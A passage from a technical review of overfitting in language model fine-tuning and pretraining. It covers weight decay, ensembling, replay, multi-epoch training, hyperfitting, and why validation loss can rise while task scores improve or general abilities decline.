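| Ensemble of two four-pass models | 38.79% |
| Ensemble of four | 40.35% |
| Ensemble of eight | 40.58% |
| One pass over the full 73 billion tokens | 39.23% |

Smaller batches, repeated passes and ensembling all raised the average, but Kim and colleagues report that weight decay did not help. They give no figures for this and do not test an explanation.

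One possible reason is that the run was too short for weight decay to have much effect. At a learning rate of 0.00003 and λ = 0.1, the timescale of decay is about 333,000 steps. If the sequences were 4,096 tokens long, as in the other experiments, the four passes took only about 61,000 steps. The gap is even larger in ordinary small-data fine-tuning, where the timescale can be 500,000 steps and the run only 500.

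As in the full fine-tuning example, a λ large enough to shorten the timescale to 300 steps would also erase most of what the model learned in pretraining. Both explanations are inferences.

The difference is more likely due to the pretrained starting point and the low learning rate than to the amount of data relative to model size. Llama 3.2 3B had a little over one token of new text per parameter. The 150-million-parameter model in the earlier experiment had a similar ratio, yet its best λ was 0.8. Four passes may also have caused too little overfitting for weight decay to correct.

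Part of the ensembles' advantage over the model trained on 73 billion tokens comes from a better training recipe rather than from averaging. The ensemble members used smaller batches, which had already added almost four points on the smaller dataset, while the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original recipe with a retuned learning rate.

### What averaging several models removes

Models trained on the same data make some errors in common and some that depend on chance, such as the order of the examples. Averaging reduces only the chance errors. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, write the squared error of an ensemble of E models as

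$$\text{ensemble error} = \text{shared error} + \frac{\text{single-model error} - \text{shared error}}{E}.$$

In the worked example, eight models that all estimate the change as 0.2y have the same error of 4.8, so averaging them does not reduce it. If each model also had its own random error with a variance of 0.8, a single model's total error would be 5.6. An ensemble of four would reduce it to 5.0 and an ensemble of eight to 4.9, but no number of models would bring it below 4.8, because averaging cannot remove the noise in the one observation they share.

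Yang and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the shared error stays bounded while the chance errors keep growing late in training. Averaging therefore lowers the error and moves its minimum later. Their language models behaved similarly. On 100 million tokens of web text, an ensemble of four had a validation loss 0.16 nats below that of a single model twice as wide, for about the same training compute. By their fitted trend, an ensemble of four performs best after about 45% more epochs than a single model. None of these runs used weight decay or dropout, so they do not show how much ensembling adds to a well-regularised model.

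The pretraining experiments of Kim and colleagues do show this. With 300 million parameters, the best single model had a validation loss of 3.57, and they estimate that averaging ever more models with the same settings would lower the loss to 3.34. Doubling the epochs and halving λ raised a single model's loss to 3.71 but lowered the estimated limit for the ensemble to 3.27. The models that worked best together were therefore more overfitted individually. A developer who plans to combine models should compare the validation loss of the combinations, because choosing each model by its own loss can lead to a worse ensemble.

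An ensemble of eight also takes about eight times as much compute to run. In continued pretraining, Kim and colleagues avoided this by averaging the weights of the eight models into a single model, which scored 41.34%, slightly better than the ensemble. The same method failed for models trained from different random weights, whose average scored close to chance on general benchmarks. They suggest that weight averaging works only if the models have stayed in the same region of the loss landscape, as models with a common pretrained starting point tend to do.

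### Mixing in pretraining data

Replay means mixing general text, like that used in pretraining, into the fine-tuning data. Developers normally use it to stop a model from forgetting what it learned earlier. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that it can also improve performance on the new task.

Language models with 150 million parameters were pretrained on general web text, then fine-tuned on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Replay moved some of the general text from pretraining to the fine-tuning stage, so the total number of steps stayed the same. The models still trained on all the target data. Without replay, they could repeat the target data up to 64 times before validation loss rose.

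Kotha and Liang expressed the improvement as data efficiency, the factor by which the target data would have to grow to reach the same validation loss without replay. With the best share of general text, this factor was 1.87 for instructions, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. Replay helped most when the target data had been scarce in pretraining, and it no longer helped in a variant where three-quarters of the target data appeared earlier in training.

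Kotha and Liang found that weight decay had only a small and noisy effect on validation loss. They used one learning-rate schedule for the whole of training, with 32 passes over the target data at the end. Their batches were so large that each pass took a single step. The learning rate was also falling towards zero, so a weight decay of λ = 0.1 would have shrunk the weights by only about 0.15% during those 32 steps. This could explain the weak effect on the target data, but they did not test that explanation.

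The form of the regulariser also seems to matter. Kotha and Liang simulated a simpler problem, a linear regression with 400 weights, in which the weights needed for the new task differed slightly from the pretrained ones. With fewer examples than weights, unregularised fine-tuning fitted the noise and did worse than random guessing. Replay greatly reduced the error, and a squared penalty of the right strength reduced it much further. In language models, however, weight decay did worse than replay.

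Like L2-SP, the penalty in the simulation pulls the model towards its pretrained weights rather than towards zero. Replay has a similar effect. If w is the change in the weights, m replayed examples with random features add about m‖w‖² to the squared error on average, plus some noise. That noise may be why replay did worse than the penalty in the simulation, and the pull towards zero may be why weight decay did worse than replay in language models. Testing this would require comparing replay with a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights, which Kotha and Liang did not do.

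They also tested replay on larger models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on web-navigation demonstrations, and its accuracy without replay was 32.86%. Mixing in general instruction data raised accuracy by up to 4.5% (apparently percentage points), while tuning weight decay without replay raised it by less than 2%. General instruction data even helped more than demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset.

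They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque. Replaying general text raised its accuracy on a Basque test of commonsense reasoning by up to 2%, and it also helped with 40 million tokens. These are the best results across several shares of replayed data. The web navigation score combines the validation and test sets, so choosing the best share may have slightly inflated that gain.

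Replay needs suitable general data and more computation. If half of the fine-tuning steps use general text, training on the same amount of target data takes twice as many steps. Developers also rarely have the original pretraining data, so Kotha and Liang used public datasets in place of Llama's.

### Regularisation, replay, ensembling and new data

Kim and colleagues also measured data efficiency, so their results can be compared with those for replay. The comparison is only rough because the multipliers in the table are relative to different baselines.

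| Method | Experiment | Equivalent amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned weight decay | Pretraining one 1.4-billion-parameter model on 200 million tokens | 2.09 times |
| Tuned weight decay and an ensemble of five | The same data and model size | 3.75 times |
| Replay | Fine-tuning a 150-million-parameter model on 4 million tokens | 1.09 to 1.87 times |

The large gain from weight decay occurred in pretraining, and neither group found a comparable gain when starting from a pretrained model. Ensembling and replay both helped in that setting, though neither provides new examples of the task. Ensembling reduces the errors that differ between models, while replay adds information about the general text that the model should still be able to predict.

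New examples reduce the noise itself. With n observations in the worked example, the error on a new observation is 4 + 4/n without regularisation and 4 + 4/(n + 4) with the best shrinkage. The best shrinkage therefore reduces the error as much as four extra observations would, whatever the size of the dataset. Four more observations are a large relative gain for a developer who has one, but hardly matter for a developer who has 100. Collecting more data, by contrast, can bring the error as close to 4 as the developer likes.

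Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, directly compared the effect of a regulariser with that of new text. They trained language models with 470 million parameters on 32 billion tokens in total, using either new text throughout or 128 passes over about 250 million tokens. Their regulariser was a second training task, in which the model fills in randomly hidden tokens. The scores below are averages over nine benchmarks, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

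| Training text | Next-token prediction only | With the second task |
|---|---|---|
| 128 passes over the same text | 9.4 | 19.1 |
| New text throughout | 26.1 | 26.9 |

With repeated text, adding the second task doubled the score and recovered more than half of the points lost to repetition, leaving a gap of nearly eight points. Samuel and Charpentier chose the balance between the two tasks that scored best on these same benchmarks, so the regulariser's gain may be slightly overstated. All of their models used a weight decay of 0.1, well below the best values that Kim and colleagues found for repeated text.

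## Can a model improve at its task while its validation loss rises?

A model can improve at its task while its validation loss rises. Researchers have found this in chat assistants, mathematical reasoning, simulated household tasks and story writing. But the size of the improvement depends on what they measured, and in the best-documented case most of it may come from the model learning to finish its answers.

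### An early report from InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) saw this happen when they trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which they introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with human-written example answers, using a dropout rate of 0.2. By validation loss, the models overfitted after one epoch. But more epochs still improved both people's ratings of the answers and the scores from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people will prefer. They therefore chose their final model by its reward score, despite the rise in loss. They also mention a similar finding from 2021.

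Dropout of 0.2 is twice the rate in GPT-2, so this is also a case where fairly strong dropout did not stop validation loss from rising. However, the paper reports the result in one sentence, without curves or figures, so it does not show how much the extra epochs helped or which epoch was best.

### Repeated worked solutions

Kopiczko and colleagues studied the effect in much more detail. They gave each model 51,200 weight updates and varied how many different examples those updates covered. With one example per batch, a model could see 51,200 examples once or 1,600 examples 32 times. The examples were long worked solutions and answers on mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation. All the models were base models with no earlier instruction training, and weight decay was zero.

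The tests were 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 198 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. The table shows accuracy averaged over GPQA and two years of AIME. The figures in parentheses are training token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training answers for which the model's top prediction is correct.

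| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% (75.7%) | 15.0% (76.6%) | 8.4% (76.6%) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% (84.1%) | 25.4% (84.2%) | 21.8% (88.5%) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% (92.2%) | 33.4% (91.6%) | 29.1% (96.1%) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% (98.0%) | 37.6% (97.7%) | 25.7% (99.9%) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

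Olmo3-7B averaged 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples and 17% after one epoch on 51,200. Over the same range, its loss on 1,000 held-out examples rose substantially. Kopiczko and colleagues trained each version only once, and because there are so few AIME problems, the standard error of an average in this table could be as large as four points. The gain from 17% to 39% is far larger than that, but the differences between 16, 32 and 128 epochs for Olmo3-7B are too small to distinguish from noise.

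The table holds the number of updates fixed, but a developer with a small dataset has a fixed set of examples and can change only the number of epochs. Another set of runs, in which Olmo3-7B trained on mathematics solutions from Qwen3-8B, allows that comparison. With the same 1,600 solutions, average accuracy was 22.1% after four epochs and 35.5% after 16. More examples helped too, as accuracy after 16 epochs on only 400 solutions was 26.1%, although that run also had a quarter as many updates.

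### Finished answers

Much of the improvement came from the model finishing more of its answers. Kopiczko and colleagues limited each answer to 30,000 tokens, and unfinished answers normally counted as wrong. The Olmo3-7B models trained for one epoch finished 24% of their answers, while those trained for 32 epochs finished about 89%.

For GPQA, an appendix separates the two effects. It covers 792 answers per model, four for each question.

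| Epochs | Examples | Answers finished | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy is the share of answers the model finishes multiplied by its accuracy on those answers. The share finished more than tripled, while accuracy on finished answers barely changed. If the 16-epoch model had kept the one-epoch model's accuracy of 43.0% on finished answers, it would have scored 42.4% overall, slightly more than it did. By this calculation, the whole gain on GPQA came from finishing more answers.

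This does not prove that the model's reasoning stayed the same. The one-epoch model probably finished easier questions more often than harder ones, so the 16-epoch model may have matched its accuracy on a harder set. Researchers would have to compare the two models on the same questions to find out. Guessing does not explain the additional correct answers. The 16-epoch model finished 537 more answers and got 212 more right, or 39%, whereas guessing among four options would give 25%.

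There are two more reasons for caution. The overall accuracies in the appendix are higher than the 11.5%, 20.2% and 34.0% in the main results for the same settings, so they probably come from a separate evaluation. The appendix also has no such breakdown for AIME, where guessing is almost useless and the gains were also large.

Users benefit when a model learns to finish its answers, but validation loss did not reflect this improvement. The end of an answer is one token among thousands, so a model can get much better at predicting it with almost no effect on the average loss.

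### The learning rate and the smaller model's decline

Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by testing several values in one-epoch runs on 51,200 examples, then used the best one for all other runs. This favours the one-epoch runs, so it can't explain why repetition did better. Tuning the learning rate for many epochs instead might have made repetition's advantage larger.

The choice of learning rate may matter more for Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy fell from 29.1% after eight epochs to 12.4% after 128. Its rate was 0.00003, compared with 0.00002 for the two larger models, and a rate that suits one pass may be too high for 128. Nobody tested a lower rate. The number of examples also fell from 6,400 to 400 over the same range, so less variety could have contributed to the decline, as could more repetition.

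Qwen3-4B became less reliable between eight and 32 epochs. Its average accuracy dropped from 29.1% to 22.9%, though it still solved close to 50% of the problems in at least one of several attempts. By 128 epochs, it had also become less capable, and that share had fallen to 37.6%. A rising validation loss can therefore accompany a real decline in performance, even with the same training method and data source that helped a larger model.

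### Training token accuracy as a stopping signal

Because validation loss was a poor guide in these experiments, Kopiczko and colleagues propose increasing the number of epochs until training token accuracy approaches 100%. They measured this accuracy on a fixed set of 200 training examples. Gains in task accuracy levelled off at about that point in all three models. Qwen3-4B memorised its examples fastest and also reached its best score earliest.

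Training loss has no clear end point comparable to 100% token accuracy. Once the model reaches that accuracy on the training answers, further training on them mostly raises its confidence.

Training token accuracy is easy to compute and needs no held-out examples, but it cannot detect harm that happens after memorisation. Between 16 and 128 epochs, token accuracy for Qwen3-4B rose only from 99.9% to 100%, while task accuracy fell by half. Token accuracy also does not show whether the examples were worth learning, because a model can memorise useless answers just as completely.

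These experiments used a separate run for each number of epochs, and the learning rate fell towards zero by the end of each run. The results therefore help a developer choose the length of a complete run. They do not show that stopping a longer run partway, when token accuracy first nears 100%, would work equally well. Measuring the task score directly is still better where it is practical.

### Agents in text-based environments

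In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models that act over many steps. One of their test environments, ALFWorld, simulates a household. The model reads a description of its surroundings, types actions such as opening a cabinet, and succeeds if it completes the task within 50 actions. They divided the tasks into "easy" types, such as cleaning an object and putting it away, and "hard" types, such as heating an object before putting it away, and trained the model only on the easy types.

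Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA for up to 50 epochs, using dropout of 0.1, no weight decay and a constant learning rate. The ALFWorld training set had 1,748 easy examples. Validation loss typically reached its minimum within the first few epochs and then rose steadily. Success on new easy tasks and on hard tasks could keep improving long after that, and in several settings the best results on hard tasks came near epoch 50. The same pattern appeared in ScienceWorld, an environment with school-level science tasks. In their main experiments, they therefore trained for a fixed 10 epochs on ALFWorld and 30 on ScienceWorld instead of stopping early based on validation loss.

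The improvement was uneven. Some late checkpoints did much worse than their neighbours, so a developer who keeps only the last one may get a bad model. It is safer to save several checkpoints and test each on the actual task.

The evidence for late improvement is weaker than it may look from the curves. The ALFWorld test had only 73 easy and 61 hard tasks. At a success rate of 30% on the hard tasks, the standard error is about six percentage points, and the best of ten or so checkpoints will look good partly by luck. The results appear only as curves, with no table of success rates and no repeated training runs.

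Validation loss measures how well the model predicts a scripted expert's actions given the expert's earlier actions, whereas in the test the model has to continue from its own earlier actions, including its mistakes. The validation examples also came from the task types used in training, so the loss could not measure progress on the hard types.

Small improvements in choosing actions can add up over a task. If a task takes ten correct actions and errors are independent, raising accuracy per action from 90% to 95% raises the success rate from 35% to 60%. In these tests, the model always took its most probable action, so growing overconfidence could raise validation loss without changing any actions.

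### Hyperfitting

An even more extreme form of overfitting can improve open-ended writing. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on 2,000 short passages of fiction until training loss was close to zero, a procedure they named hyperfitting. They trained all the weights for 20 epochs at a very low learning rate of 0.000001, without weight decay, and validation loss never fell.

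They wanted to fix a known weakness of greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Language models often get stuck repeating a phrase this way, because each repetition becomes part of the text the model continues from and makes another repetition more likely.

People compared the models' continuations of 300 passages from Wikipedia, news and fiction with the original text. The table shows how often they preferred the model's continuation or judged it equally good. The middle column shows results for ordinary random sampling, a common way to avoid repetition.

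| Model | Length of continuation | Original, greedy | Original, sampling | Hyperfitted, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 96 tokens | 12.0% | 31.8% | 44.6% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 224 tokens | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 96 tokens | 37.7% | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 224 tokens | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 tokens | 35.0% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 224 tokens | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

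Hyperfitting's gains are large compared with greedy decoding from the original model but smaller compared with sampling, and the gains over sampling disappear for the two larger models on short continuations. Hyperfitting therefore fixed a problem that sampling already partly fixes, and its advantage was clearest on long texts and for the weakest model.

After hyperfitting, Llama 3.1 8B's average loss on the same test passages rose from 2.57 to 4.63 nats, and the average probability of its top prediction rose from 48% to 74%. When the actual next word differed from that prediction, the model often gave it very little probability, even if the prediction was also reasonable.

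The models did more than recite their training passages. Fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training data. When Carlsson and colleagues blocked the models from continuing such runs, the rating for Llama 3.1 8B on the longer texts fell only from 42.9% to 41.2%.

The content of the training data seems to matter less than one would expect. Training on the same passages in a different order changed about 30% of the model's top predictions. A model trained on news did better than one trained on fiction, even at continuing fiction. In a test that kept the number of updates at 5,000, TinyLlama's text remained much less repetitive even with only 16 training passages.

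### A change in ranking as well as confidence

Hyperfitting makes a model more confident, as lowering the temperature does, but it also changes which token ranks first. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 57%, token B 35% and token C 8%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 72%, 27% and 1%, so A still ranks first. Another model might give 27% to A, 72% to B and 1% to C. This distribution has the same entropy as the temperature-scaled one, but greedy decoding now picks B.

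Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Temperature*. They trained TinyLlama on 2,000 examples for 260 epochs without weight decay. They then lowered the original model's temperature to about 0.59 to match the hyperfitted model's entropy, and generated 30 texts of 256 tokens with each version. The type-token ratio in the table is the number of different tokens in a text divided by its total number of tokens.

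| Measure | Original | Original at temperature 0.59 | Hyperfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of predictions, in nats | 2.08 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.400 | 0.397 | 0.684 |
| Repetition of token pairs | 59% | 60% | 14% |
| Same top token as the original | 100% | 99.7% | 57% |

Lowering the temperature did not reduce repetition, as expected with greedy decoding, because temperature never changes which token ranks first. The tiny differences between the first two columns are probably due to rounding. The last figure in the table is the informative one, showing that the hyperfitted model ranked a different token first 43% of the time.

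A closer look at 256 of the hyperfitted model's token choices found that 61% had also been the original model's first choice. The original model had ranked another 26% between second and tenth, and the remaining 13% lower. Many of the tokens ranked second to tenth were near-synonyms or changes of style. A single such change can break a loop, because all later predictions are then based on different text.

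The useful changes in ranking seem to depend on the context. To test whether the model had simply learned to favour certain words everywhere, Li and colleagues took the 500 tokens whose ranks had risen most and raised their logits in the original model by a fixed amount. This did not reduce repetition at any of the five strengths they tried, and the strongest setting made it much worse. The test is incomplete because it only promoted tokens and did not suppress the ones that cause loops.

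Much of the change happens in the last layers. Training LoRA adapters in only the last five layers of TinyLlama reduced the repetition of token pairs from 59% to 35%, compared with 33% for adapters in every layer and 14% for full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also found that activations in the final layer varied in many more directions after hyperfitting. This might help the model distinguish rarer tokens, but they did not show that it causes the new rankings.

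No one yet knows why training loss near zero should improve rankings on new text. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a general tendency to rank acceptable tokens first. A higher loss leaves more room for bad candidates near the top. If the correct token has a probability of 30%, for example, the other 70% may be spread thinly over hundreds of tokens or sit on one wrong token. The loss is the same in both cases, but greedy decoding makes a mistake only in the second. At a training loss near zero, the correct token must come first almost everywhere. Carlsson and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

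### What lexical diversity leaves out

A higher type-token ratio means that a text repeats words less often, not necessarily that it is better. A list of unrelated words would score close to 1, and shuffling a text's words or replacing a true name with a false one leaves the ratio unchanged.

Carlsson and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to continue a passage about the English cricketer Norman Yardley's 1950 season. The original model repeated the same sentence about matches and runs. The hyperfitted model wrote a varied and fluent paragraph, but it included the claim that Yardley played in two one-day internationals that year, although the first one-day international took place in 1971.

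Human ratings are better evidence than the type-token ratio, although people comparing two short continuations may not check facts. Li and colleagues also used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B scored at most 0.08 with greedy decoding before hyperfitting, 0.67 to 0.74 with a recent sampling method, and 0.82 to 0.91 after hyperfitting. But in a comparison of several kinds of text, hyperfitted Llama-3.2-3B scored only 0.27 on fiction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their diversity measures do not cover coherence or factual accuracy.

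The effect also varies across models, so a developer can't assume that training to zero loss will fix repetition in a given model. Full hyperfitting raised the type-token ratio of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.315 to 0.434 but hardly changed the repetition of token pairs, which went from 66.0% to 65.2%. Using LoRA on the same model reduced the repetition to 24.8%.

### Possible explanations

Learning to finish is the explanation with the most direct support, but that support is only a breakdown of GPQA scores after training. A stronger test would force the one-epoch model to stop reasoning before the limit and give its answer. If its accuracy then rose to that of the 16-epoch model, learning to finish would explain the whole difference. Kopiczko and colleagues did not try this. Learning to finish also can't explain hyperfitting, since the raters compared continuations of fixed length.

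Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning brings out skills the model acquired in pretraining. Kopiczko and colleagues favour this explanation, and some of their results fit it well. They trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on either 400 solutions with correct final answers or 400 with wrong ones. Training on the wrong solutions gave higher accuracy on GPQA (29.3% against 23.4%) and AIME 2024 (40.0% against 37.3%), and slightly lower accuracy on AIME 2025 (33.3% against 34.2%). If the model had been learning mathematics from these solutions, the wrong answers should have lowered its accuracy.

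Teacher quality mattered surprisingly little on very small datasets. After 32 epochs on 200 solutions, Olmo3-7B averaged 24.5% with solutions from Qwen3-8B and 21.6% with solutions from Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a tenth the size of Qwen3-8B. With larger datasets, the stronger teacher was clearly better. Neither result is conclusive, because a solution with a wrong answer can still contain mostly sound reasoning, and the wrong solutions probably came from harder problems. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by sampling many answers from the untuned model and checking whether it sometimes solves the same problems.

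*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) provides related evidence by comparing a LoRA adapter trained repeatedly on the same reasoning solutions with one trained without repeating any solutions. After a further epoch on everyday instructions, the model trained without repetition reasoned as well as before, while the model trained by repetition had got worse. Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost performance. That is too few to teach reasoning from scratch, so the skill must have survived in the weights. Preventing the model from ending its answer early, or prompting it to continue, recovered less than half of the lost performance, so stopping too soon was only part of the problem.

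This experiment also shows a drawback of repetition that a test straight after training would miss. A developer who plans to train the same adapter again should also measure the task score after the later stage. The difference may depend on reusing the adapter, because each LoRA update has a larger effect when the matrices A and B are larger. If the developer instead merges the first adapter into the model and trains a new one, the new adapter starts at the same small size however the first was trained.

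Finally, many tasks have more than one good answer, but validation loss gives credit only for the one in the dataset. Suppose a problem has two equally good solutions that begin with different words, and each appears in half of the validation examples. A model that gives each first word a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats on that word. If it comes to prefer one solution and gives it 99%, the average loss rises to

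$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.99 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.01 \approx 2.31.$$

Both models solve the problem every time. The loss is more than three times as high for the second model because it uses only one method to solve the problem.

The InstructGPT paper's results fit this explanation. Repetition helped the model that wrote answers, for which many responses can be good, but harmed the reward model, which had to predict which of two answers a person preferred. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, each answer came up several times in a single pass and the reward model overfitted. Grouping the comparisons by prompt avoided this and improved both validation loss and accuracy. But the two models differed in other ways too. People agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model could also have suffered from memorising noisy labels.

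The fact that problems have several valid answers explains why validation loss can rise without harm, but not why the task score improves. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by collecting many correct solutions to each validation problem and adding up the probabilities the model gives them. If that total rose while the probability of the reference solution fell, the rise in validation loss would reflect the model favoring a narrower set of solutions rather than losing skill.

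## What gets worse as validation loss rises?

As validation loss rises, a model can keep its task score but lose other abilities. In the clearest recent example, O'Neill and colleagues measured a decline in general instruction-following on the customer datasets where validation loss began to rise after about two epochs. Researchers have also found worse calibration, more copying of training text and, in some experiments, a lower score on the task itself.

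### Eight epochs on customer data

O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and added the smaller Qwen3-1.7B for comparison. They trained each model on 5,000 examples from one of four customer datasets, which they call support, leasing, security and docs. They ran one, two, four and eight epochs as separate runs, so that the learning rate decayed fully in each.

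They tracked validation loss, a task score and IFEval. The task score came from an evaluation built with the customer, in which another language model scores the answers. IFEval is a general test of whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

For both 8B models, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs with both training methods and on all four datasets. It then kept rising through epoch eight, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. Even the eight-epoch models predicted held-out answers better than the untuned models, whose loss was several times the minimum. Qwen3-1.7B overfitted more than the 8B models. The formula that Ni and colleagues fitted to pretraining runs would suggest the opposite, because it has larger models tolerating fewer epochs.

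The task score held steady or rose through eight epochs. Elsewhere, O'Neill and colleagues say it did not improve after about two epochs, so any gains after that were probably small or uneven.

IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations of model, method and dataset. In the worst reported case, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on the support data, the score fell from about 0.78 before tuning to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. Only about 0.05 of that 0.44 drop had happened by the second epoch, which contradicts O'Neill and colleagues' conclusion that most of the damage comes from fine-tuning at all and that extra epochs only deepen it. Their conclusion fits the information-extraction datasets better, because IFEval was already low there and stayed flat. Scores fell about as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

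On average, training on any one customer's task for eight epochs also lowered the score on each of the other customers' tasks, by between 0.05 and 0.44. The same training raised a model's score on its own task by 0.32 to 0.66 for docs, support and security, but barely at all for leasing, where the untuned models already did well.

Validation loss is a poor gauge of this damage. O'Neill and colleagues repeated an eight-epoch run of Qwen3-8B on the support data with a constant learning rate instead of a falling one. Validation loss was almost the same (0.13 against 0.14), but IFEval was 0.15 instead of 0.39, and the task score was also lower. This was a single run. In another experiment, they replaced AdamW with Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, for one epoch of full fine-tuning. Task scores were about the same and validation loss differed by at most 0.012 nats,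 but the models trained with Muon scored an average of 0.09 higher on IFEval. How much general ability a model loses therefore seems to depend on the optimiser and learning-rate schedule as well as the length of training.

### The customer evaluations

The task scores need careful reading because the same evaluations shaped the training data. To produce each training example, a model drafted an answer, an evaluator graded it and explained its faults, and the model revised it until it passed; only passing answers went into the dataset. A model that closely imitates these answers will therefore tend to score well, even if it has become worse in ways the evaluation does not cover. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this and use IFEval as an independent check.

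The filtering also removes most wrong or contradictory answers, so these datasets contain few noisy labels. Memorising such labels can reduce accuracy, as Wu and colleagues showed for linear models. If a developer's examples contain many errors, the task score may fall within eight epochs.

All three authors work for Baseten, which serves AI models for customers, so they have a commercial interest in fine-tuning. The finding that fine-tuning erodes general instruction-following runs against that interest. The customers are anonymous, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

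### Fresh examples and repeated examples

If validation loss starts to rise after two epochs, a developer could stop there or collect more examples and train longer. O'Neill and colleagues tested the second option on three of the datasets, using LoRA on the two 8B models. They trained on 10,000 and 15,000 examples for one, two and four epochs.

Using fresh examples instead of repeating old ones lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons where the model processed the same total number of examples, by 16% on average. For instance, 10,000 examples used once gave a lower loss than 5,000 used twice. Increasing the data from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered validation loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average. In one-epoch runs, going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples cut it by about 20% for the leasing task but only 8% for the security task, and model size made little difference.

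More data did not make longer training worthwhile by this measure. With 10,000 or 15,000 examples, validation loss was always higher after four epochs than after the better of one or two. Between one and four epochs, IFEval scores fell in ten of the twelve combinations, by an average of 0.15. Each score comes from only 50 prompts, so its standard error is up to 0.07, but a drop in so many combinations is unlikely to be due to chance.

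These results do not contradict Kopiczko and colleagues' finding that repeating a few worked solutions gave higher task scores than one pass over many. Their repeated runs also had a higher validation loss. O'Neill and colleagues measured task scores in the larger-data runs, but tested each run on only 50 examples, too few to show whether training on fresh or repeated examples was better for the task.

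### Validation loss as a ranking of models

Within a single training recipe, lower validation loss went with better answers. O'Neill and colleagues scored 220 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B that differed in learning rate and batch size. They calculated the Spearman correlation between loss and task score, which is −1 when a lower loss always means a higher score and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was −0.88 for Qwen3-8B with LoRA and −0.38 for the same model with full fine-tuning, with the two Llama groups in between. The relationship did not hold for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on leasing and support, which had only eight runs each, with losses close together.

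All of these runs lasted one epoch, so they ended before validation loss would normally start to rise. Differences in loss between them mostly show how well each learning rate and batch size suited the model. The result supports using validation loss to choose those settings, but not to choose the number of epochs. In the eight-epoch runs, the task score did not rise with the loss.

Loss also did not rank models well across families. On some datasets, untuned Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size, but the judges rated the Llama answers lower. Across all nine untuned models, the correlation between loss and score was only −0.35, although within each family a lower loss went with a higher score on every dataset. Task scores are therefore a better basis than loss for choosing between a Llama and a Qwen model.

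### Falling task scores

The task score itself can fall, as it did for Qwen3-4B after many repetitions of the same worked solutions. Chandok and Park (2026) report another case in *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*. Behavioural cloning trains a model to imitate a person's actions, here clicks in an image-labelling program. The researchers pretrained a 95-million-parameter model on simulated sessions from nine tasks, then fine-tuned it on a new task, clicking every shape that matches a template. The score is the share of test images in which the model clicks all the matching shapes.

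With 500 example sessions, the score was 76.6% after 1,000 steps and 64.8% after 2,000. A dropout rate of 0.1 in the transformer and a weight decay of 0.01 did not prevent the drop. But with only 150 sessions, longer training improved the score.

Chandok and Park attribute the drop to overfitting, but overfitting should normally do more harm to a model trained on the smaller dataset. The two percentages correspond to 196 and 166 successes out of 256 test images, a difference of about three standard errors, so the choice of test images probably doesn't explain the drop. Variation between training runs still could, since Chandok and Park do not report repeating these runs. They show only the training loss for this experiment, so it is unclear whether validation loss rose as the score fell.

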